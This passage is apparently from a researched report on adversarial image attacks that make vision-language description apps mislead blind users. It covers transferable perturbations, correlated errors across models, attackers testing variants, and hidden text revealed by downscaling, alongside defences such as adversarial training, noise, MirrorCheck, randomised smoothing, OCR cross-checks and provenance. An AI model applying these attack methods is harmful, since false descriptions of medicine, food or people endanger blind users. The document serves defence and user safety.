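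They flagged 0.53 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the merged text and summary. The last figure is 4.9 times the first. The table breaks down the totals.

| What participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculation | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
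| Sound claims, flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

The 4.9 figure includes the mistaken flags. The improvement is larger for false claims alone, from 7 to 63. But nine descriptions contain more false claims than one does, so participants also had more to find. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false claims each version contained, so the share that participants caught is unknown. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and the researchers had picked difficult pictures, none of which was an attack.

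When participants had several descriptions, they looked for contradictions. Differences between descriptions led to 112 of the 118 flags for the merged text and summary. With a single description, they had to rely on weaker signs, such as missing detail or hedged wording. One woman judged a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although the description had among the most factual errors in the study.

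This method can't expose a false claim that appears in every model's description. The summary would list such a claim under "agreements", and the same woman said agreement made her feel "pretty secure". Another participant flagged a correct detail about Romania on the map because it appeared in only some of the descriptions. If an altered picture led to false descriptions from two models out of three, a user might distrust the correct one.

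### When one picture fools several models

Comparing models works well if they make different mistakes. If three models each describe 5% of pictures wrongly and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.0125% of pictures (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or one in 8,000. Even on those pictures, they would confirm one another only if they made the same mistake.

Real models are less independent than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They did so more often when the models were more accurate, or when they shared a developer or an underlying design. The study covers language models in general, so it doesn't give a figure for image descriptions, but it suggests that 0.0125% is too low even without an attacker.

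The assumption that different models make independent errors is much less reliable when an attacker has altered the image. The attacker computes the perturbation on several encoders at once so that it will transfer to others. It pushes every model it fools towards the same target, so a second model's false answer sounds like independent confirmation.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on historical photographs, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the altered photographs fake in 100% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. If these failures were independent, all three models would be fooled together roughly 25% of the time (1 × 0.675 × 0.375). The table compares this with the ordinary 5% errors, assuming that the user asks each model once.

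| Result | Ordinary errors of 5% | Altered historical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No false answers | 85.7% | 0% |
| One false answer | 13.5% | 20% |
| Two false answers | 0.7% | 54% |
| Three false answers | 0.0125% | 25% |

The majority answer is nearly always right when the errors are ordinary, but it is wrong about 80% of the time for the altered photographs. The user still hears some disagreement about those photographs in about three cases out of four.

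Asking each model three times, as Chen and colleagues' prototype does, would produce nine descriptions, of which about six would be false on average. If the answers were independent, all nine would be false less than 2% of the time, so the user would nearly always get a warning. But most of the descriptions would still contain the falsehood.

These figures are only illustrative. The success rates are averages over eight photographs, and any one photograph might fool a model every time or hardly ever. The rates also count verdicts of "fake", not descriptions of a false scene, and the models may have reached those verdicts partly by noticing the noise. The failures may be correlated too, since a perturbation that transfers well to one model probably transfers well to others. All three models could be fooled together between 5% and 37.5% of the time, depending on how much the failures of GPT-5.4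 and Claude overlap.

An attacker can also test pictures on popular apps and send only the ones that fool them all. If 25% of pictures fool every app, an attacker who tests ten can expect to find about two or three to send.

The newer models that Shahgir and colleagues tested did somewhat better. If their failures on the ImageNet pairs were independent, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 would all be fooled about 14% of the time, and at least two would be fooled about 55% of the time. That study used larger perturbations and a different test for success.

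Users can't solve the problem by finding one model to trust. Gemini did worst on the historical photographs, but a related version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the only model of six to recognise the altered Roaccutane package. Someone who checked that picture with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 would have heard from all three that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

The safest way to use several apps is therefore to check elsewhere when they disagree about something important, and never to settle the matter by majority vote. Some tools effectively take such a vote. Charli-Jo (2026), in *Layers of image description*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, recommends the "PiccyBot Mix" setting in the PiccyBot app. By her account, such systems run an image through several models, keep the details on which the descriptions agree, and treat any detail found in only one as suspect. This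 should remove many ordinary hallucinations. But if an altered picture leads two of three models to the same false description, this method would remove the correct one and present the false one confidently and consistently.

Models also often disagree about unaltered pictures, for example about the colour of a chair, so people may learn to ignore disagreement. An attack would more often make models disagree about the main subject, such as whether a mushroom is a death cap or an oyster mushroom, and users would probably take that more seriously.

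### Asking the same model twice

Asking the same app again is the quickest check but one of the weakest, because the encoder normally computes the same embeddings from the same pixels each time and only the wording varies. A second answer may differ if the perturbation has only partly worked. Claude called the historical photographs fake in fewer than half of its answers, so a second question could well have exposed a contradiction. But for the Roaccutane picture, five models gave the same dangerous answer five times in a row.

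Follow-up questions have the same weakness, because the model answers from the same altered picture and its extra details will tend to fit the false description. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, users of the VisionPal app asked follow-up questions in 68% of their recorded uses. Asking for the exact words printed on a package or page is more promising, because commercial models could often still read altered print.

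Rewording a question can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to an attack. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Gemini first described some clothes as not going together, then as an ordinary casual outfit after a slight rewording of the question.

Using two apps may amount to asking the same model twice. Ten of the 15 people in Chen and colleagues' study had used both Be My AI and ChatGPT, which run on OpenAI models. The two apps may use different versions or instructions, so their answers can differ, but agreement between them is weak evidence that a description is correct. Users can't always avoid choosing apps that share a model, because several services don't disclose which model they use.

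According to Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI*, the screen reader JAWS for Windows can show a description from ChatGPT beside one from Anthropic's Claude, and users value having both because it helps them spot hallucinations. But JAWS gives one short description by default, and the user has to ask for more detail or add the Shift key to the command to get both.

At the rates for the historical photographs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would both be fooled about 25% of the time. Adding Gemini would not lower that figure, because it was fooled every time. Another app helps only if it sometimes resists a picture that fools the others.

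Freedom Scientific replaced Gemini with Claude in 2024 because Claude hallucinated less. But a model that makes few mistakes on ordinary pictures may still be easy to attack. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most easily fooled of the three commercial models Shahgir and colleagues tested.

Comparing answers is also less useful for pictures of people. The models in Chen and colleagues' prototype often refused to describe people or gave vague answers, such as that someone had "well-defined eyebrows", which left little to compare. Someone checking a stranger's dating photo might learn almost nothing from a second app.

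### Reverse image search

A reverse image search looks for online pictures that resemble the one a user submits. It might find the original photo or a page that names the person in it, but a perturbation can mislead the search too. Google identified the altered photo of Donald Trump as Elon Musk, though it recognised Trump in the unaltered version.

A search can also return nothing useful. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of the serial killer Ted Bundy to match an AI-generated face, Google, Bing and the Russian search engine Yandex all returned generic results. A blind user checking a stranger's photo would find nothing to contradict a false description, and might find that reassuring.

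These examples show that a search engine isn't necessarily an independent check, because it starts from the same altered pixels. There are too few of them to estimate how often such searches fail. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AI models that can search the web, and doubt that searching would prevent identity swaps.

Searching for words is safer, and it led the model to the right name for the altered news article. A user could also look for a product's name in the text of a shop's listing, which a screen reader can read without an image model.

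### Retaking, cropping and taking a screenshot

People who have the object can photograph it again, which often helps with ordinary errors caused by blur or bad framing. A new angle may also weaken a faint printed perturbation. If someone has put a false label on a package, a second photo of the same side will show the same label, but a photo of another side might show the product's real name.

A user can't retake a picture that someone else sent, and downloading it again gives the same pixels. They could open it on a laptop and photograph the screen with a phone. The camera would blend and shift the colour values, so a faint perturbation might well stop working. None of these studies tested photographing the screen, and framing a screen without seeing it is hard. If the description changed, the user wouldn't know whether the cause was a defeated attack or a bad photo.

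Taking a screenshot is easier but usually changes the picture much less. Screenshots of Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures still misled reverse image search. Shrinking or compressing the picture did little to weaken Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on GPT-5. Blurring the picture weakened the attack more, but also makes small print harder to read.

Cropping is unreliable too. The perturbation normally covers the whole picture, so part of it remains in any crop. Attackers can also make it more likely to survive cropping by using random crops when they search for it. A blind user may not know where to crop.

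Cropping can remove useful evidence. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the article's text protected every model. A user who cropped a screenshot of such an article to the photograph, to get a fuller description, would remove that protection.

Cropping or resizing a picture may work better against the attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, in which hidden words appear only when a service shrinks the picture. The attack depends on which pixels the software combines, and cropping changes that. The hidden words would probably become garbled or disappear, although an attacker might hide them in a way that works at several sizes.

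Chen and colleagues list changing the picture as one way to get different descriptions, but their prototype only repeats questions, rewords them or switches models. No one has tested whether blind users could detect more falsehoods by comparing descriptions of several versions of one picture.

### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person who looks at an altered picture sees the source image, because the attacker has kept it recognisable. A volunteer can therefore read "Roaccutane" on the disguised package, whichever models the perturbation fools.

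None of these studies measured how often volunteers or interpreters catch false descriptions of altered pictures. People in either role should easily catch a wrong name on a box, a wrong date on a letter or a man described as a woman. They may do worse when recognizing the error takes expertise. Many sighted people can't tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom, so a volunteer might see the mushroom clearly and still accept the wrong name.

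A human helper who uses AI could also be misled by the same picture. Aira's interpreters sometimes use AI for unfamiliar questions, which could include identifying a mushroom. It is probably safer to ask the helper to describe the picture or read the label before telling them what the app said, because someone who hears a plausible description first may look only for obvious mistakes.

How the person receives the picture also matters. Be My Eyes (2026) offers free video calls with volunteers in more than 150 countries. In *Be My Eyes*, a podcast conversation from Hadley, which teaches people with vision loss, a speaker explains that callers point the phone's camera at something while the volunteer tells them how to move the camera. This works for a tin or a letter, but to show a volunteer a picture stored on the same phone, the caller would probably have to open it on another screen first.

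Aira's system is better suited to image files. Aira's *In Case You Missed It* presents Access AI as a free feature that describes a photo the user takes or uploads, and says the user can have a human interpreter verify the description. Aira's App Store listing calls this option Aira Verify. According to a user in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer*, the interpreter sends back either an "OK" or a revised description. The interpreter can therefore compare the description with the same picture the AI received.

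### Delay, money, privacy and independence

Asking a person takes longer than asking an app a second question, though often not by much. The speaker in the Hadley conversation says calls to volunteers often last under two or three minutes. Calls can occasionally be slow to connect. Be My Eyes' *Service incident 2026 06 01 Call connection issues* (2026) describes an outage of about 37 minutes during which users reported delays of up to a minute.

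Even a short delay may matter when people use descriptions many times a day. In 2023, Be My Eyes reported that its AI resolved Microsoft customers' support problems in a third of the time taken by calls with a live Microsoft agent. Only 10% of customers who tried the AI went on to speak to a human. The company counted the other 90% as successes, but a customer who believed a false answer would also have had no reason to ask for a human. These are the company's own figures, and they concern technical support, not checking pictures.

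Money is a smaller obstacle for occasional checks. Be My Eyes volunteers help for free, and Aira (2024) launched Access AI with free verification and a free five-minute call each day. Frequent professional help is harder to provide. Semafor reports that Aira has had trouble finding qualified interpreters, and that AI costs it less than people do. Aira plans to lower its prices as a result, but cheaper AI descriptions would not help a user who needs a person to check one.

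Privacy is a more serious problem. Some Be My Eyes volunteers have posted videos of their calls on social media. Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026) reports that this happened on fewer than 0.002% of calls, or 30 in 1.5 million, and says that the company bans volunteers it can identify. The true number may be higher, because the company can count only the posts it learns about. Most of these volunteers recorded the call with a separate device, which the app can't prevent.

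Some people don't want to show private information to a stranger, even a trustworthy one. Hanuschock and Silverman report that a significant majority of disabled people in the wider survey considered privacy at least as important as the efficiency and independence that AI gives them. A user may therefore be reluctant to show a volunteer a bank letter or medical result, even though a false account number or dose in it could do great harm. A fraudster who sends an altered invoice would benefit from that reluctance.

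Not everyone has someone to ask. In the replies to Charli-Jo's post, one woman wrote that she always asks people about anything important, and called it a privilege to have so many around. Charli-Jo replied that as a widow she no longer always has someone to tell her what is happening in a film. Volunteers can partly make up for this, but calling a stranger about every picture would take away much of the independence that attracted people to AI descriptions.

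Most users will therefore save human checks for cases that seem important. Charli-Jo recommends asking a human about medicine, food safety, money and legal decisions, and using everyday apps for product images and social media photos. This makes sense for ordinary errors, where the amount of checking should depend on the likely harm. But most product and social media pictures come from other people, which makes them the easiest for an attacker to alter. A user who follows the advice would ask a person to check a pill bottle from her own cupboard but trust an app to describe a stranger's dating photo.

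Be My Eyes lets users set up groups of friends or relatives whom they can call instead of strangers, which keeps private material such as a letter away from unknown volunteers. Calling such a group offers no protection if the person who answers is the one who altered the picture, so a user who doubts something a relative sent would do better to ask somebody else.

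## Can the models and services be made to resist altered images?

Developers can make attacks harder, but no defence stops them all, and some of the best defences make a model worse at reading ordinary print. Only the maker of a model can retrain it. Be My Eyes, which sends its pictures to an OpenAI model, can still change a picture before sending it, check the answer afterwards, or track where the picture came from.

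### Training encoders on altered images

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes adversarial training as the standard defence. Developers attack their own model during training and add the altered pictures to the training material, labelled with what they really show. The first version for CLIP, called TeCoA, used ImageNet's fixed list of labels. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this training can badly distort the embeddings of things that aren't on the list.

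Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It starts with a copy of the CLIP encoder and adjusts the copy to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many pictures x:

> max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over every altered picture z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy. In each round, a short attack searches for the altered picture whose embedding is furthest from that of the clean picture, and training then moves that embedding back toward the clean one. Clean pictures keep nearly the same embeddings, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part. The training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

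Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA, an open model, produce six chosen texts, including a web link and advice to sell stocks. They had full access to the model and altered 25 pictures for each text, with a budget of 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded with the ordinary CLIP encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at the same budget. They concluded that such attacks on users were "no longer possible".

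That claim was too strong, because an attempt counted as a success only if the exact text appeared. A description that drifted to some other false subject counted as a failure. When the attack only had to make the description worse, image changes within the same limit still cut the FARE model's caption score from 102 to 41, on a scale that compares captions with human-written ones.

FARE also does much worse when pixels can change by up to 8/255, the limit Zhang and colleagues used for most of their attacks on commercial models. Malik, Naseer and Khan report in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) that targeted attacks on it again largely succeeded. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also finds only limited gains from this kind of training against stronger attacks.

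Malik and colleagues blame the requirement that the new embeddings stay close to CLIP's. They trained LLaVA to work with a public encoder whose developers had trained it from the start on altered pictures, with captions from the web. In a small test with 25 pictures and three target captions, this model resisted the targeted attacks at 8/255. The table shows how the encoders performed when the attacker had full access and a budget of 8/255 but was not aiming for a particular false answer. The scores for reading text and for blind people's photos are the percentages of questions answered correctly, with 500 pictures in each test.

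| Encoder in LLaVA | Reading text in photos | Blind people's own photos and questions | Avoiding invented objects (no attack, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 43%, falling to 0% | 44%, falling to 0% | 86 |
| FARE | 31%, falling to 6% | 44%, falling to 24% | 77 |
| Trained on altered images from the start | 39%, falling to 16% | 42%, falling to 23% | 83 |

FARE reduces the model's accuracy at reading text, which is what blind people most often want from it, by more than a quarter. The newer encoder reduces it much less. Neither has much effect on accuracy with blind people's own unaltered photos. That is encouraging for people who take blurred or badly framed pictures, but LLaVA answered fewer than half of the questions about these photos correctly to begin with. A current commercial model would start from a higher score, so its accuracy might fall further. On attacked images,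 the newer encoder did no better than FARE with these photos but much better on the text questions.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate without protecting it from the strongest attack. When Malik and colleagues applied it to the rest of LLaVA but kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, averaged over four sets of questions, and the model still failed completely under that attack. With the newer encoder, the same training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered it on unaltered pictures from 51.9% to 49.4%.

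Publishing a more robust encoder may also help attackers. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *VEAttack* that more robust encoders made the models using them harder to fool, but images altered to fool those encoders were also more effective against other models. This is probably because an attacker can shift a robust encoder's embedding only by adding features that resemble the target, and other encoders respond to those features too. The study tested untargeted attacks, so it is uncertain how much this helps an attacker who wants to produce a specific false description.

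### Cleaning the picture or adding noise

A service that can't retrain the model can change the picture before sending it to the model. Compression did little against Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, and averaging neighbouring pixels still let more than half of their attempts through.

Malik and colleagues had more success with random noise. Adding it to each picture just before LLaVA received it raised the ordinary model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the specially trained models, and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered pictures. They argue that an attack pushes the embedding into an unstable position, where a little noise tends to move it back towards the right one. The similarity between the embeddings of the altered and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added more noise.

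Malik and colleagues also simulated an attacker who expected the noise and averaged the search over many noisy copies, and the defence still helped considerably. It failed against attackers who knew the whole process and fully adapted to it, and they present it only as a practical measure against people who lack that knowledge.

The perturbations in this test may have been unusually fragile, because the researchers computed them for one model. An attacker who needs a perturbation to transfer to other models uses several encoders and random crops, which favour coarser patterns that noise might disturb less. Noise could also hide small print that is already hard to read in a blurred photo. Stronger noise protects better but would hide more of the print.

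Another approach, diffusion purification, uses an image generator to remove the perturbation by partly redrawing the picture. Earlier researchers tried it on images meant to make models break their rules. In a description service, the generator could redraw an illegible dose as a clear but wrong one.

Malik and colleagues tried warning the model by adding a note to the question saying that the picture might have been, or certainly had been, altered. The ordinary model's captions barely improved under strong attack.

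### Drawing the description and comparing

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting altered pictures instead of repairing them. A program gives the model's description to an image generator, which draws a new picture from it, and then compares the embeddings of the two pictures. If the model has described a death cap as an oyster mushroom, the new picture will show an oyster mushroom, and the similarity should be low.

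In one test with the captioning model BLIP-2, the average similarity was 0.73 for clean pictures and 0.50 for altered ones. The program flags any picture whose similarity is below a threshold set between such values. It was 79% to 99% accurate on three captioning models, depending on the attack and settings, but only 73% to 85% accurate on LLaVA.

The same perturbation may also fool the encoders used for the comparison. If an encoder represents the death cap as an oyster mushroom, the two pictures will appear to match. Fares and colleagues therefore pick the generator and the comparison encoders at random from a larger pool, and slightly change the encoders' internal numbers each time. They report that this version remains useful against an attacker who knows every model in the pool.

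False alarms would be a serious problem in a service where few pictures are altered. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered pictures but also flags 10% of clean ones, and one picture in 1,000 is altered. Out of 10,000 pictures, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 999. A blurred, tilted photo of a tin would probably set off the detector more often, because the generator would draw a sharp, centred tin. Some of those alarms would be useful, since a poor photo often leads to a wrong description. Fares and colleagues' main tests don't cover this kind of photo.

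The method also catches some false descriptions better than others. A generated image of a letter dated 21 May looks much like a letter dated 19 May, so a changed date or account number would probably go undetected. Each check requires generating an image, which adds cost and delay to every description.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

The defences so far rest on experiments, and a cleverer attack might defeat them. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. In the standard form, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, that answer can't change if the total alteration is smaller than

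> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that produce the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, so 99% becomes about 2.33. To measure the total alteration, one squares the change in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Because p comes from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

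With the noise level σ at 0.5 and 99% agreement, the guaranteed limit R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a small picture, that is less than 1/255 per value. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total of about 12.2, more than ten times the limit. Noise at σ = 0.5 would also make most print unreadable. This fits the complaint by Zhang and colleagues that the guarantees take a lot of computation and usually cover changes even smaller than those people can't see.

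Descriptions pose another problem because a model rarely writes the same sentence twice, so there is no most common answer to count. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this by having another program sort each response into a category, such as harmful or harmless. They also calculate that the method can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual with little loss. A service could in principle use this to guarantee that "edible" won't turn into "poisonous", but the guarantee would not cover the rest of the description. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says that guarantees for a whole vision-language model remain difficult.

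A stable answer can still be wrong. If a model misidentifies canned pears as peaches in a badly lit photo, smoothing may guarantee the same wrong answer for slightly altered versions of the photo.

### The argument over adapted attacks

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future, because attackers have repeatedly adapted to new defences. In 2017, two researchers got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. A later team examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven worked only by spoiling the gradients that attack programs follow. The models still made the same mistakes, and attackers could find them by estimating the gradients in other ways. In 2020, a third team broke thirteen more defences. Florian Tramèr, who led that work, also co-wrote the May 2026 study.

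Attackers can also test their pictures before using them. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 independent variants has a 64% chance that at least one will work, or 95% with 60 variants. In one test by Zini and colleagues, altering a picture using a model's own encoder took about 100 seconds on a single high-end processor, so 60 variants would take under two hours.

Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial training has survived this kind of scrutiny, but object that it scales poorly and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The newer encoders partly address that objection. In Malik and colleagues' tests, accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 0% with ordinary CLIP to 14% with FARE and 30% with their best model, averaged over four sets of questions. The attackers in those tests had full access to the model, which nobody outside OpenAI has to the model behind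 Be My AI.

Attacks that relied on transfer did much worse. Schlarmann and colleagues used another open model, OpenFlamingo, to alter pictures, then gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the ordinary encoder and 108.8 with FARE, which is about as high as for unaltered pictures. But they limited the changes to 4/255 and computed them on an ordinary encoder. Mei and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would do better with a robust one.

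Adding random noise to each picture makes private testing less useful to an attacker. A picture that fools the service once may fail the next time, when the noise is different, so the attacker has to find one that works reliably. A service could also watch for accounts that upload dozens of nearly identical pictures, but an attacker could test them on the same model through another product.

Present evidence suggests that these defences would stop many careless or low-effort attacks, but a patient attacker would still succeed. The defences are worthwhile against someone altering thousands of product photos, since most of the altered photos would fail to deceive the model. They offer less protection against a former partner who needs only one altered picture to work.

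### A separate text reader or a second encoder

A description service could run ordinary OCR software alongside the vision-language model and compare the results. If the OCR finds "Roaccutane" on a package that the model describes as Natalben, the service could withhold the description. A service could get part of the same benefit by telling the model to copy out all the text before it answers, because commercial models could often still read the print in altered images when asked.

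To defeat the comparison, an attacker would have to make both programs report the same false word. Song and Shmatikov used Tesseract's internal calculations to find changes that fooled it, and changes found that way might not affect a vision-language model. A service could make the attack harder by keeping secret which OCR program it uses. If that program read the full-size picture, the comparison might also expose hidden words like those in the Trail of Bits attack, which appear only after the picture is shrunk, because the model would report text that the OCR program hadn't found.

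The comparison doesn't help with mushrooms, faces or anything else without writing, and it wouldn't detect a false sticker, because both programs would read it accurately. OCR also often fails on blurred photos, so a service that treated every failure as a warning would constantly interrupt the people who find photography hardest. A better rule would be to warn only when both programs produce clear but different text, and to treat an unreadable label as no evidence either way. None of these studies tested this kind of comparison on altered pictures.

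Running different encoders in parallel would do something similar for pictures without text, and would spare users from having to compare apps. In Zini and colleagues' tests, Phi-3.5-Vision hardly ever described the attacker's target, even at a budget of 51/255, but it still gave a wrong description 97% of the time. With a second encoder like that, a service could detect that something was wrong but could not tell what the picture showed.

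Zini and colleagues attacked each encoder separately. A real attacker would target several at once, so a pair of encoders would catch fewer attacks than this result suggests. Poor photos would also make the encoders disagree more often, causing more false alarms.

### Showing where a picture came from

A provenance record can help show whether an image has been altered, without relying on what the model perceives. A camera that supports such records computes a short code from a photo's pixel values and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes even one pixel value, the code computed from the altered image won't match the signed one. C2PA, an industry standard, uses signed records that can also list later edits.

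Legitimate edits also break a simple signature, including the shrinking that nearly every service does. Zhang and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that may solve this, though they regard the solution as hypothetical for now. With these methods, someone who crops or shrinks a signed photo can attach a mathematical proof that they made only permitted changes, so the recipient doesn't need the original to check this.

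A missing record doesn't show whether an image has been altered. Many cameras don't create one, older pictures have none, and platforms often strip attached data when they recompress an image. Screenshots normally lack the original's record too. A service that treated every unsigned picture as suspicious would warn about most family photos and news images, but if it treated them as safe, an attacker could delete the record to avoid a warning.

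A valid record can show that a particular camera took a photo of oyster mushrooms, but not that the mushrooms in the photo are the ones in the basket. Editing software can also sign an altered picture, and the record may then accurately list an edit without showing that it was meant to deceive.

A description app can much more easily confirm that a photo is unaltered if the user takes it inside the app, because the pixels come directly from the phone's camera and no stranger has had a chance to change them. As long as nobody has tampered with the phone or the app, the app needs no outside record of where the photo came from. Blur and bad framing don't matter, because the check depends only on the source of the pixels. The app can't determine who has handled a received file, and even a picture from the user's own gallery may have come from someone else.

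In-app capture therefore protects the pictures that were already least exposed to pixel attacks, and it doesn't protect against false stickers. It would still help a service decide where to use its other defences. The service could apply added noise, a second encoder and MirrorCheck only to files from elsewhere, such as a stranger's product photo, so that blind users' blurred in-app pictures of tins and letters don't lose detail or set off false alarms. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

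## What should the interface tell the user?

If a service has reason to doubt a picture, it still has to warn the user in words she will hear and act on. Today's warnings are about mistakes in general and appear mostly in help pages and legal terms, which people read, if at all, long before they ask about a particular picture.

### What services warn about now

Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) added explicit restrictions on Be My AI. Users agree not to rely on it in an emergency, or rely on it to read a prescription dosage, check food for allergens, or replace a cane or guide dog. They also agree not to make it the only basis for an action that could harm anyone. The company tells users not to cross a street with help from the AI or a volunteer. It warns that the AI can "hallucinate", and asks users to judge each answer's accuracy and have a person review it if they doubt something important.

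That advice is hard to follow for the most sensitive pictures. Be My Eyes also forbids users from sharing health or bank information through the app, except with a company's support desk or a trusted member of their own group. On a strict reading, someone holding a prescription label may not rely on the AI or show the label to an ordinary volunteer.

Microsoft's general terms say that its AI services are no substitute for professional advice, according to TechRadar. Android Authority quotes a blunter warning from the terms for Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant: "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice." Neither warning is specific to Seeing AI. Apple's and Microsoft's warnings about their screen readers cover medicine, navigation and financial documents.

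None of these warnings mentions that someone might alter a picture to mislead the user. They sort the risk by subject, regardless of who supplied the image, so a shopper could follow all of them and still trust a description of a seller's photo. Many people probably don't follow them. Respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey, which predates the new terms, were already using AI to read tax forms and medicine directions.

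### Confident wording

An app could have the model include words that signal uncertainty in its answers. Blind listeners pay attention to such wording. For example, one woman in Chen and colleagues' study was reassured by the lack of a "perhaps".

But how much a model hedges depends on the same embeddings as its description. If a perturbation works well, the embeddings of a death cap resemble those of a clear photo of an oyster mushroom, so the model would probably hedge little more than it would for a real oyster mushroom. A weaker perturbation might leave the embeddings between the two and lead to more hedged wording. Hedging would therefore tend to reveal only the attacks that partly fail. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured hedging in answers about altered pictures.

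A percentage has the same problem. Suppose a company finds that answers marked "95% sure" are right 95% of the time on the pictures people ordinarily send. An attacker sends only pictures that produce a wrong answer, so the figure doesn't apply to them.

Hedges can be unhelpful on ordinary pictures too. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe a thermostat set to 75 degrees. One description gave the setting as "approximately 77 degrees" and another as approximately 73. A listener can't tell whether "approximately" means the dial was hard to read or is just the model's usual phrasing.

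### Declining to answer

A model could also decline to answer when a picture doesn't contain enough information. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested this with 98 videos of household objects filmed by blind and low-vision people. Their 882 questions were divided equally between the appearance of objects, their position, and things the videos didn't show. The correct answer to every question in the last group was that there was not enough information. One of these questions asked what was written on a parcel whose text the video didn't show, and the paper's example gives the incorrect answer "Amazon".

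Seven open models scored between 56% and 78% on appearance, between 46% and 64% on position, and between 8% and 18% on the unanswerable questions.

The scoring may make the models look worse than they were. The instructions for writing unanswerable questions included examples such as "Is there an X in the image?", to which "no" would often be a reasonable answer. The models were also small and are now old, so current commercial models may do much better.

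The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary. All seven improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored no more than 50%. Two improved much more, but they also began to decline questions they could have answered. An app that did this would probably frustrate people whose photos are often blurred or badly framed.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, wants systems to signal uncertainty early enough for users to act on it (Hildebrandt, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, 2026). He also says the hardest questions get the most confident answers, though the video test measured whether answers were correct, not how confident they sounded. A survey of 106 people with visual impairments shaped the choice of tasks, but no blind users tested whether a model's refusals helped them.

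Even a model that always declined when evidence was missing, as with a blurred label, would probably describe an altered picture, because a successful perturbation gives it plenty of information about the wrong thing. The model might decline if the user asked for a detail that the target picture lacks, such as an expiry date, but the user would then probably blame her own photography or the sender's.

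Refusals can have other causes. In 2023, while people were testing Be My AI on GPT-4, Be My Eyes warned that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons, and that the app might refuse some images. Testers objected to losing information that sighted people get by looking around. An app that declines to describe an image should say why, because the user's best response depends on the reason. She can retake a blurry photo, or ask a person about a picture that the app isn't allowed to describe. If the app suspects tampering, she needs to be wary of whoever sent the picture.

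### Long answers as a safeguard and a burden

A longer answer gives the listener more chances to notice that something is wrong. When Grok recommended the worn-out shoes, it mentioned Air Jordans, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models should explain their reasoning to help users notice such errors, but they didn't test the idea with blind users, who already complain that the answers are too long.

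Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the length in *Say It My Way*, the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani described. Of the eleven blind participants, four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, which can include people with some usable sight. Each completed five tasks with Be My AI in a laboratory, then used it in daily life for ten days and shared their conversations with the researchers.

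| | Laboratory | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 55 | 363 |
| Median words from the user | 20 | 10 |
| Median words from the app | 242 | 160 |

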